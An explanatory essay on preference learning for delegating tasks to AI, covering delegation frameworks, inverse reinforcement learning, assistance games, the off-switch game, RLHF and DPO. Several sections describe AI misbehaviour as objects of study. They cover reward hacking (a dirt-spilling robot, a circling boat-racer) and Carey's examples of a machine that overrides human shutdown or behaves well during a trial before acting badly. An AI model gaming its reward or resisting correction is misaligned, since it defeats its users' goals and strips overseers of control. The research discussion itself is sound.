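# Preference learning as a basis for delegating to AI systems, and its limits when several people are served

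## What it means to delegate to an AI system and to learn a preference

Preference learning is the part of artificial intelligence research concerned with inferring what a person wants from their choices, ratings, words or corrections, in a form that can guide what a machine does. Product recommendation is a familiar application. The subject has become more important as people have begun to give AI systems whole tasks instead of single questions. Someone who books her own flights can avoid early mornings without telling anyone that she hates them. If she delegates the booking to an AI system, how well it serves her depends a good deal on whether it has learned that preference. Learned preferences can support quite a lot of this delegation when one person relies on one system. It is much less settled how much they can support when several people share the system and want different things from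 it.

### Handing over a task

Much of the vocabulary comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a research agenda on preventing human extinction from AI, though the terms don't depend on that concern. ARCHES describes the relationship between people and AI systems as delegation, in which people who want something done hand responsibility for it to one or more systems. Critch and Krueger chose the word partly so that their account, which places agency with the humans, would not require a machine to have a point of view.

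*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, describes delegation as transferring authority and accountability as well as responsibility, and distinguishes it from merely dividing a job into smaller pieces. Today's AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, also accept vague requests in ordinary language. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of delegation failures, points out that users therefore give up some say over how the work is done, as well as the work itself. For example, the request "Book me something sensible to Lisbon in March" leaves the agent to choose the airline, the hour, the price and the neighbourhood.

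A system's principal is the person or institution it acts for. A stakeholder is anyone with a claim on how the system behaves, whether or not they instruct it. In the Lisbon case, stakeholders might include the employer who pays for the trip and the colleague who has to come along.

Delegation gets more complicated as the numbers grow, so Critch and Krueger label each arrangement by counting the humans first and the AI systems second. In single/single delegation one person relies on one system: a traveller asks an assistant to arrange her week in Lisbon. If she sets one agent looking for flights and a separate one looking for hotels, the arrangement is single/multi. A family that shares one assistant for its summer holiday is engaged in multi/single delegation. Should each member of the family bring an assistant of their own, and the assistants have to settle on dates among themselves, that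 is multi/multi. (A bundle of programs can count as one system or as several, depending on what one wants to analyse.)

The "single human" in these labels can be an institution. Critch and Krueger let an institution count as one stakeholder if it is united and organised enough for a system to model it as though it were one person. A firm with a settled travel policy and an office that enforces it probably qualifies, but a partnership whose members are quarrelling over the budget probably doesn't, even if all its instructions come from the same email address. Critch and Krueger leave where to draw the line as an open research question. The question is awkward because disagreements inside an institution drop out of the analysis once a designer counts it as one stakeholder. They also expect delegation by one stakeholder to a powerful system to become delegation by many before long.

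Most technical writing on these problems uses the word "alignment", meaning roughly that a system behaves well according to the values of some other entity. Critch and Krueger organise their agenda around delegation instead, because that idea extends more easily to groups. We can roughly say what it means for one system to be aligned with one person, but it is far less clear what it would mean for a system to be aligned with several people who want different things.

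### Comprehension, instruction and control

Suppose a chief executive, Alice, delegates part of her work to an employee, Bob. She needs some idea of how Bob works and what he can do, which Critch and Krueger call comprehension. She has to convey her wishes in a way he will understand, which is instruction. She also needs control, which is a way to limit the damage if he ignores or badly misreads her, such as cancelling his building access or firing him. The same three needs arise with machines. Debuggers and tools for visualising a neural network help with comprehension, code and typed requests are forms of instruction, and an owner can exercise control by shutting down or dismantling a machine.

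In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch describes comprehension as information passing from the delegate to the person delegating, and instruction as information passing from that person to the delegate. The person needs control when that exchange has failed and they have to take the task back. In his example, the owner of an email account that starts sending spam closes it and sends her messages another way.

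Critch and Krueger more or less grant that pulling the plug can be seen as an instruction interpreted by the laws of physics, but they think it should be treated as a special case because it can override every other channel. Legal thinking about present-day agents has reached a similar view. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a right for account holders to let an automated proxy use their accounts for them. This right is revocable by definition, on the ground that delegation without revocation begins to resemble giving the account away.

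Preference learning is a form of instruction, which Critch and Krueger define as any flow of information from a person, about what she would find useful, that steers a system towards it. They count recorded data and live interaction as channels for instruction, alongside code and typing. A system that adjusts its suggestions when a traveller rejects a hotel is taking instruction from her, though she may not think of it that way. This does not tell her what the system will do next week or let her stop a bad booking. A system could model her tastes very well and still be opaque and hard to switch off, so success at preference learning is not much evidence of her comprehension of the system or control over it.

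### Preferences, utilities, rewards and policies

A preference, in the technical sense, is a comparison. A person prefers one option to another if she would rather have it. For example, suppose the traveller can choose from three flights. Flight A costs £180, leaves mid-morning, is direct and takes two hours. Flight B costs £160 and is also direct and takes two hours, but it lands after midnight. Flight C costs £90, but it leaves at dawn, involves a change and takes seven hours. She prefers A to B and B to C.

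A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a higher number means a more preferred outcome. For her ranking, 3, 2 and 1 will do, and so will 100, 99 and 1, since only the order carries information. Choices under uncertainty call for more than an order. Imagine offering her flight B for certain, or else a gamble that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise. If she is indifferent when *p* is 0.8, then setting the utility of A at 1 and of C at 0 fixes the utility of B:

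u(B) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

The numbers now also measure how much she minds. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences over such gambles satisfy four consistency conditions can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function. The scale's zero and unit are still arbitrary, so multiplying all her utilities by ten, or adding fifty to each, would describe the same preferences.

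A reward function is the score that a learning system is trained to increase, and it need not match anybody's utility function. A designer who has never met the traveller might define the reward as minus the price in pounds, minus ten for every hour of travel. Flight A then scores −200, flight B −180 and flight C −160. The formula looks reasonable but ranks the flights in the reverse of her order, because it ignores dawn departures and midnight arrivals and undervalues her time.

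A policy is the rule that determines what a system does in each situation. "Book a direct morning flight if one costs under £200; otherwise show her the two best options and wait" is a policy. Preferences rank outcomes, whereas a policy selects actions, often before anyone knows what outcome will follow. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and feedback, the reward function connects preferences to the policy. Developers choose the reward, and training adjusts the policy until the reward is high.

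In practice, the word "preference" has a less precise meaning than in this example. Developers who train systems on human judgments use those judgments as an indirect measure of the intended reward. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the practice draws on economics, philosophy, control theory and deep learning, each with its own assumptions about what a preference is.

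### Why nobody can write the whole objective down

Critch and Krueger define preference learning as the task of ensuring that an AI system can learn to behave according to the preferences of another system, such as a human. They illustrate it with a chief executive who asks an employee to help increase the company's profits. She hopes he will do this without conspiring to replace her with someone more effective or hacking into a competitor's bank account. She states neither condition, and she couldn't list everything she hopes he won't do, so he has to infer most of her wishes from the social context. He also has to balance following her request literally against using his own judgment. Taking the request completely literally would be dangerous, but if he substitutes his own judgment so freely that profits never rise, he will soon lose his job.

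Instead of having the machine learn a preference, designers could write down a score for it to maximise. Critch and Krueger give the example of a cleaning robot whose objective is to pick up as much dirt as possible. Once the floor is clean, the score stops rising unless the robot spills the dirt out again, so it earns the most by endlessly spilling and collecting. In an older version, from Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), a clever agent brings in a load of dirt each morning and quickly cleans it up. Designers use such scores because, as Russell and Norvig observe, weighing the dirt collected is easier than determining how clean the floor is, even though the owner wants a clean floor.

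The cleaning robot is a thought experiment, but Critch and Krueger also cite a real case that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark reported in 2016. A reinforcement learning system that was supposed to maximise its score in a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish two problems in such cases: reward misspecification, in which the designers give the system an imperfect or incomplete objective, and reward hacking, in which the system exploits the resulting loophole to score well while defeating the purpose.

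Designers can sometimes solve the problem by writing a better rule. Tomašev and colleagues note that tasks differ in how much success depends on preference and in how easily anyone can check the result. A fixed criterion works well for a mathematical proof, which either passes a checker or fails. At the other extreme, they expect "Design a compelling logo" to need a human who keeps specifying what is valuable over several rounds of feedback. Booking a trip falls somewhere in between. Rewarding the robot for a clean floor instead of for collected dirt would stop the spilling, but it would not account for the vase on the side table, and a patch for the vase would not account for the sleeping child. The case for preference learning rests on tasks like this, where the designer can fix each omission after noticing it but cannot notice them all beforehand.

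### Learning a preference without serving it

In his 2020 post *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety*, Critch defines preference learning more narrowly than he did with Krueger, as finding out what people prefer and expressing it in a way that can steer an artificial agent's policy. In reinforcement learning, preference learning is usually called reward learning because it produces a reward function. Under this narrower definition, the learning can succeed whether or not anyone uses the result on the person's behalf. The definition is worth keeping because the difference between learning preferences and acting on them matters in practice.

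Critch and Krueger reserve the term preference alignment for the full problem of aligning a system's behaviour with a user's preferences, which includes both learning what she wants and acting to satisfy it. An advertiser only needs to learn what she wants. Critch expects that advances in preference learning will most likely be used to model consumers just well enough to make products they want to use or advertisements they want to click on. For example, a booking site that has learned how much our traveller dislikes dawn departures can put the mid-morning flight at the top of her screen. It can also raise the price of that flight, for her alone, to just below the point at which she would take the early one instead. The second use requires knowledge at least as accurate as the first, so better inference does not by itself make the benign use more likely.

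Critch and Krueger also warn that a system, or the institution that runs it, could win a person's trust by satisfying her short-term preferences and later exploit that trust in ways she will regret. They recommend usually or always deploying preference learning within a method for preference alignment. The advice is sensible, but it is addressed to whoever builds the system, and in the booking case the builder is the one with a reason to ignore it.

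Even if the builder is honest and the system acts on what it learns, two limits remain. The first arises when the traveller brings her family. The system could learn perfectly that she prefers Lisbon to Oslo, that her husband prefers Oslo to Lisbon and that their daughter would rather stay at home, but those rankings alone don't determine where the family should go. Comparing how strongly each person feels doesn't settle it either, because each person's utilities have their own arbitrary zero and unit, so 0.8 on her scale has no fixed relation to 0.8 on his. Something other than preference learning has to determine how their rankings count towards a single decision.

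The other limit applies even when she travels alone. If she books the dawn flight, she may care more about money than anyone thought, or she may have misread 6 a.m. as 6 p.m., and the click is the same either way. Critch and Krueger write the inference as an equation, B(p) = b, where b is the observed behaviour, p is the preferences behind it, and B is everything about a person's beliefs, attention, memory and planning that turns preferences into behaviour. To solve for p, a system needs some account of B, which the clicks alone do not provide.

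## The case for an assistant that is uncertain what its principal wants

The simplest way to solve the equation B(p) = b is to assume that people are good at getting what they want. If the traveller's bookings are the best available to someone with her preferences, a system can search for the preferences that would make those bookings best. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this method, called inverse reinforcement learning, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley later developed it into what is probably the strongest theoretical case for delegating to a machine that learns preferences. In their version, the machine's only goal is the person's, but it starts out unsure what that goal is and treats her behaviour as evidence.

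### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning runs the usual training process in reverse, from the behaviour to the reward function. Suppose a person chooses action 1 in every situation she meets. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the subject, gives the condition that Ng and Russell proved a reward function must meet for her behaviour to be optimal. For every other action *a*,

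(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward in each situation, P₁ and Pₐ give the chances of moving between situations under actions 1 and *a*, I is the identity matrix, and γ discounts later rewards. (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is how much each situation is worth to her if she keeps choosing action 1. The condition holds when she would never gain by trying *a* instead.

If every reward is zero, the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0 and holds whatever she does. Someone who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another, so all behaviour is optimal for her. The same is true of any constant reward. More plausible rewards can also fit the same behaviour. A traveller who always books the direct mid-morning flight may hate early starts, or she may hate changing planes. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They proposed choosing the reward function that makes her action beat the next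 best by the widest margin, while keeping the rewards small. That yields a single answer, but the researchers chose the rule for selecting it, so the rule adds no information about what she wants.

More data helps only if it is the right kind. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a learner that can set the person a series of different tasks can identify her reward function if she is fully rational, but the problem is impossible to solve without any assumption about her rationality. Instead of just watching the traveller, an assistant could offer her a choice between a direct flight at dawn and a mid-morning flight with a change, and see which she takes.

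### A game with one objective that only one player knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) addresses two further difficulties by treating the person and the machine as players in a game, instead of having the machine only watch her. The first is that a machine that adopted a person's reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself in the morning. This is easily solved by giving the machine the fixed aim of maximising reward for her. The harder difficulty is that inverse reinforcement learning treats her as though she were alone, when someone teaching a pupil to make coffee would do more than make it efficiently. A good teacher explains the steps and shows where the spare beans are, and a good pupil asks what the button with the steam symbol does.

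Their model has two names, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the assistance game. Formally it is a list:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of states the world can be in. Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the machine, and T gives the probability of each next state once both have acted. Θ is the set of things the human might want, and θ is the one she does want. For the traveller, θ might be the number of pounds an extra hour of sleep is worth to her. The reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) depends on the state, both actions and θ, and both players receive the same amount. P₀ is the probability distribution over the starting state and θ, and γ is again the discount.

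Both players know P₀, but only the human observes θ. The machine therefore has the right objective from the start without knowing what it is. It begins with a probability distribution over Θ and updates it as she acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the machine chooses its actions using only the current state and this updated distribution.

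The shared reward gives both players reasons to communicate, even though the objective doesn't mention teaching or learning. In one example, a person wants some mixture of paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. She makes two items while the machine watches, and then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. At the start, the machine treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If θ is 0.49 and she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a machine that assumes she is acting as she would alone will conclude from two staples that θ is below 0.5, act on the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the machine's. In the optimal solution, she makes one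 of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas a solitary expert would do so only when θ is exactly one half.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a machine learned from demonstrated routes across a map. An "expert" demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, while an instructive one also visited the other good areas. The machine did significantly better after learning from the instructive demonstrator, across 500 different reward functions. Because the demonstrators were programs, the simulation tested the theory but did not study how people teach.

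Asking questions is useful for a similar reason. A question takes a moment of the person's time, but it is worthwhile if the answer could change the machine's actions enough to make up for that time. A machine whose reward is already fixed and known would have nothing to ask about.

### When it pays to wait for permission

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off because, in Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. In the game, the machine moves first. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its intended action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the machine off. Only she knows what the action is worth to her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of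 the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats this as a move by Nature, which draws the value from a probability distribution and shows it only to her.

Suppose the assistant has found the traveller a cheap ticket that she can't return. With probability 0.7 it suits her and is worth +10. With probability 0.3 it falls in a week when she has to be at home, and is worth −20. If the assistant switches itself off, she gets 0. The other two options come to:

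Act at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

Wait, if she never errs: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The gain of 6 comes entirely from the bad tickets that she stops. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The result depends on her decision carrying information about whether the purchase is good. If lightning were just as likely to shut down the machine before a good purchase as before a bad one, waiting for the lightning would never beat acting.

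People do make mistakes, however. Let the traveller err with probability *e*, so that she sometimes rejects a good ticket and sometimes approves a bad one. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.3 × (−20) × e = 7 − 13e

Waiting beats acting as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 46%. Consulting someone barely more reliable than a coin flip is worthwhile here because acting without her is worth so little. A constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a person who errs more often when little is at stake, which strengthens the case for waiting.

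### What happens as the uncertainty runs out

The tolerance for error shrinks quickly as the assistant learns. In the table, the ticket's two possible values stay the same and only the probability that it suits her changes.

| Probability that the ticket suits her | Value of acting | Value of waiting if she never errs | Error rate below which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
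| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | none |

An assistant that is 99% sure should override anyone who errs more than one time in fifty, as most people do. Critics of the argument worry about this because the better the assistant learns preferences, the less reason it has to accept correction.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept the arithmetic and think it sometimes gives the right answer. An autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is a bad judge of whether the car is doing it. If the machine's 99% confidence is accurate, overruling its principal benefits her on average. The principal may also know something the machine doesn't, such as a strike at the airport, but a machine that allows for this is not really 99% confident. On this reply, the danger is a machine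 that is more certain than it has reason to be.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that we should expect unearned certainty in software that people write. In the ticket example, if the programmers left out the possibility that she might have to be at home, the assistant calculates that acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10 − 10e. It therefore buys the ticket if there is any chance that she errs, although acting is still worth only 1 to her. Her objections can't help, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero, so the assistant attributes her "no" to error.

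Carey's own example uses a sign error. One action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In one case in ten, a bug makes the machine calculate 2 + 52θ instead. The risky action then looks better than the safe one whatever θ is, so the machine takes it regardless of what the human recommends. The bug and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, and she then loses 50. This lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5, and she can never gain more than 2, so she is better off not playing. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no incentive to follow it. If the programmers instead hard-code the machine to obey, she can recommend the safe action and then shutdown, and the expected value rises to 0.9. This protection fails if the faulty machine can find a way to act that never gives her the chance to shut it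 down.

A natural response is to test the machine's model before trusting it. In one proposal, the machine follows human suggestions for a trial period and afterwards acts on its own only if it predicted those suggestions well. Carey describes a machine whose software gives the same label to a good action and a bad one. The machine predicts the human's choices perfectly throughout the trial, then takes the bad action forever.

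None of this refutes the theorem, which assumes that the machine's probabilities are right. Carey disputes its use as a substitute for a working off switch, because people want a switch for when other things have gone wrong. Designers also can't ensure safety by making the machine unsure of everything. Reasoning over every possible world and every possible set of values is computationally infeasible, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine less confident than its evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for someone to verify, that works even if the rest of the program is badly wrong, and thinks such a system could probably fit within the assistance-game framework.

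That seems the right lesson to draw. Critch and Krueger cite Carey's result when they discuss corrigibility, a system's tendency to cooperate when its creators intervene to correct it. The result supports their separation of control from instruction. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) offers further support. In its game, the human signals her preferences and the machine estimates her utilities with a learned model. If she is fully rational, the machine never disables the switch. If her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch enabled only if its model retains some uncertainty. Uncertainty is necessary here, but Carey's examples show why it is not sufficient.

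### Whether the machine should assume that it is being taught

The paperclip example raises the question of whether people in the game act to teach the machine or just to get things done. The machine should read their actions as lessons only if they are teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares the consequences of wrongly assuming that people are teaching with those of wrongly assuming that they are not.

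In one example, a robot is trying to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and it watches a person take the pavement. If grass is forbidden, she always takes the pavement. If it is allowed, a "literal" person, who isn't thinking about the robot, picks either route half the time, while a "pedagogic" person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes the person is literal puts the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds. A robot that assumes she is pedagogic puts it at 1. If grass is allowed and she just happened to prefer the pavement that day, the second robot will be certain that grass is forbidden.

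Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds in any game where both sides share a payoff. Writing U for the payoff, with the person first and the robot second, they obtained:

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The proof combines three inequalities. The two outer ones hold because each robot is by definition the best response to the kind of person it assumes. The middle one holds because a person who adapts to a literal robot does at least as well as one who doesn't. A robot that interprets a teacher literally therefore does at least as well as one that mistakes a literal person for a teacher.

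They then analysed data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 online participants, who moved across a grid whose three colours of tile could each be safe or costly. Some participants were simply earning points, while others knew that another person would learn from their route. As the proof predicted, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with the first group than the literal robot did with the second. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did better than the pedagogic robot with the second group, although that difference was not statistically significant. This may be partly because the model of a teacher, which had matched human data well, described only 70% of the second group better than the literal model did. Simulations suggested that this mixture could not account for the pedagogic robot's whole shortfall, so people must have departed from the model in other ways.

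Giving the robot a better model of people, the obvious repair, made no difference. Milli and Dragan showed that it can even do harm, because a model that is better at predicting what someone with a given goal will do may be worse at inferring her goal from what she did. Their evidence may not apply to robots, though, because the participants thought they were teaching a person, and people may teach machines differently.

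Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pedagogic reading on other grounds. Their human and robot take turns adding blocks to a structure that could become either of two shapes. At a certain point, placing a block at the side is her only good move if she wants one shape, which we can call the target. It is one of two equally good moves if she wants the rival shape. A literal robot that gave the target a probability of *b* beforehand will raise it, after seeing the side move, to at most

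2b / (1 + b)

If *b* is 0.3, this comes to 0.46, so the robot still builds the rival. It also builds the rival if she makes the other move. Whenever *b* is below one third, no move gets her the target, the shape she wants, however rational the robot takes her to be. If the robot instead expects her to be teaching, it infers that someone who wanted the rival would have made the other move, so it switches to the target.

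The literal robot makes the same calculation here as on the grass. Its caution protects a person who isn't thinking about the robot but frustrates one who is trying to tell it something. Lazarski and Fisac argue that the pedagogic reading gives people more control over the outcome even if it describes them poorly, though their proof covers only games in which a single move can settle what a person wants. Their argument is persuasive for someone who has learned how the robot reads her, but it offers little to someone who doesn't know that her choice of pavement counts as a message. The choice between the literal and pedagogic readings therefore depends on how well the robot's users understand it.

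### From toy games to building houses

For years, the theory had a more practical weakness in that hardly anyone could compute its solutions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be rational. Researchers still worked with small grids and about ten possible goals or fewer.

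*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that helps a player build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might gain by keeping the human from building. The shared reward of an assistance game gives it no such incentive. The method that worked trains a network to predict both the plan and the player's next moves, then uses those predictions to search ahead. Working with a simulated player, this assistant built about 27% of the house and cut the player's own building actions from 200 to 158.

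Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the assistant with real players, who built the same house alone and with different helpers. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, players gave the assistant 3.1 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for a system trained to imitate one. Players particularly liked that after they broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant would remove the others. This is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, though every goal in this setting is a definite arrangement of blocks. The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings, which Laidlaw and colleagues judged hard to apply to the game.

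One proposal is to replace RLHF with assistance games in training language models, but so far it is only a sketch. Each chat message would count as a move, and a written task description would serve as the hidden goal. A second language model would play the user, and a third, which could see the description, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask clarifying questions and less to gain from merely convincing the user that it had succeeded.

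Much would depend on the model used to simulate the user. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight simulated players in Minecraft. Those that simply maximised reward, as the theory's rational human does, predicted real people's behaviour badly and built much faster than real people did. The researchers chose a simulated player that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. How it turned a goal into actions was therefore based partly on recordings in which the researchers already knew what each person was trying to build.

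## How preferences are learned from comparisons in practice

Chatbot developers have mostly relied on RLHF, which is simpler than an assistance game. People compare a system's outputs, and training makes the system produce more of the kind they preferred. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes its version as a special case of the assistance game in which the human can only state preferences. This restriction has a practical advantage, because someone who can neither perform a backflip nor program one can still tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip.

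### From pairs of answers to a policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides the usual procedure into three phases. First, the developer fine-tunes a language model on examples of good answers. The model then writes two answers to each prompt, people mark which one they prefer, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the language model, now called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

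Fitting a reward model requires a rule that connects scores to choices. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

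Suppose labellers prefer itinerary A to itinerary B 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1, so the gap between their scores is ln 3, or about 1.10. If labellers also prefer B to C 75% of the time, the gap between B and C is also ln 3. The gap between A and C is then ln 9, or about 2.20, so the model predicts that labellers will prefer A to C 90% of the time, although nobody has compared the two. But if labellers actually chose A over C only 60% of the time, no three scores could reproduce all three percentages.

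Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it tries to reduce

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the labeller preferred and y_l is the one she rejected. When A wins 75% of its comparisons with B, the average loss is 0.69 if the model scores them equally, 0.65 if the gap is 2.20, and 0.56 if the gap is 1.10. The loss is lowest at ln 3.

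Adding five points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predictions nor the loss, so the zero point of these scores is arbitrary, as it is for utilities. The gap between two answers' scores measures how reliably people choose one over the other, which may have little to do with how much they care. For example, a traveller who always takes the cheaper of two identical flights would produce an enormous gap, even if the saving is only a pound.

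In the last phase, a policy that simply maximised the score could drift towards answers unlike any that the labellers had compared, where the reward model is least reliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy in training and π_ref is the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are. It is the average, over answers drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under π and its probability under π_ref. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

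The policy that solves this problem exactly multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so they sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives itineraries A and B equally often, and A's score is higher by ln 3. With β at 1, the new policy chooses A over B 75% of the time. With β at 0.5, this rises to 90%, and with β at 0.1 the odds are 59,049 to 1. When the penalty is weak, the chatbot can almost always choose an answer that labellers only moderately prefer.

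### Dropping the separate reward model

Reinforcement learning on a large language model is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip it by rearranging the solution above. If π is the best policy for some reward function, then that function must be

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

Z(x) is the rescaling term. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer to the prompt, which is hopeless in practice. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives

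loss = −ln σ(β ln [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

Every term in this expression is a probability that one of the two language models can compute. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The adjustment is larger when the policy currently ranks the rejected answer above the preferred one. This method, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs neither a separate reward model nor newly generated answers during training.

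Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on language models with up to 6 billion parameters. In one test, models summarised Reddit posts and GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones written by people. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for standard RLHF at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to RLHF's in 58% of direct comparisons. These results support DPO as a way of using the same comparisons with less computation. DPO still assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes how people choose, and any flaws in their choices carry over to the trained model.

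### From backflips to instructions

Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that comparisons could teach behaviour that is hard to specify in code. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, then compared video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and a comparison took three to five seconds on average. The reward model and the policy learned at the same time, so people kept judging the policy's latest behaviour.

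On eight simulated robotics tasks, the method used 700 human comparisons and nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which received the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons each. The method matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but in Qbert it never learned to pass the first level from human feedback. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

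The backflip had no ready-made reward. The researchers themselves supplied 900 comparisons in under an hour, and a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. The timing of feedback also mattered. When all the comparisons were collected at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, for example, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endlessly repeating rallies.

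Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors. The first phase of training used example answers to about 13,000 prompts. To train the reward model, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. The last phase used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers.

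Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should have come entirely from a supplied text, InstructGPT's output included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. These results were strong evidence that comparisons worked for getting a language model to do what a prompt asks.

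### Where the scores come from now

By 2026, developers were combining human comparisons with several other sources of reward. In mathematics and programming, they can often replace the reward model with an automatic check. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a correct answer earns a positive reward and an incorrect one earns nothing. DeepSeek-R1, an influential example, learned to reason through problems largely by this kind of training.

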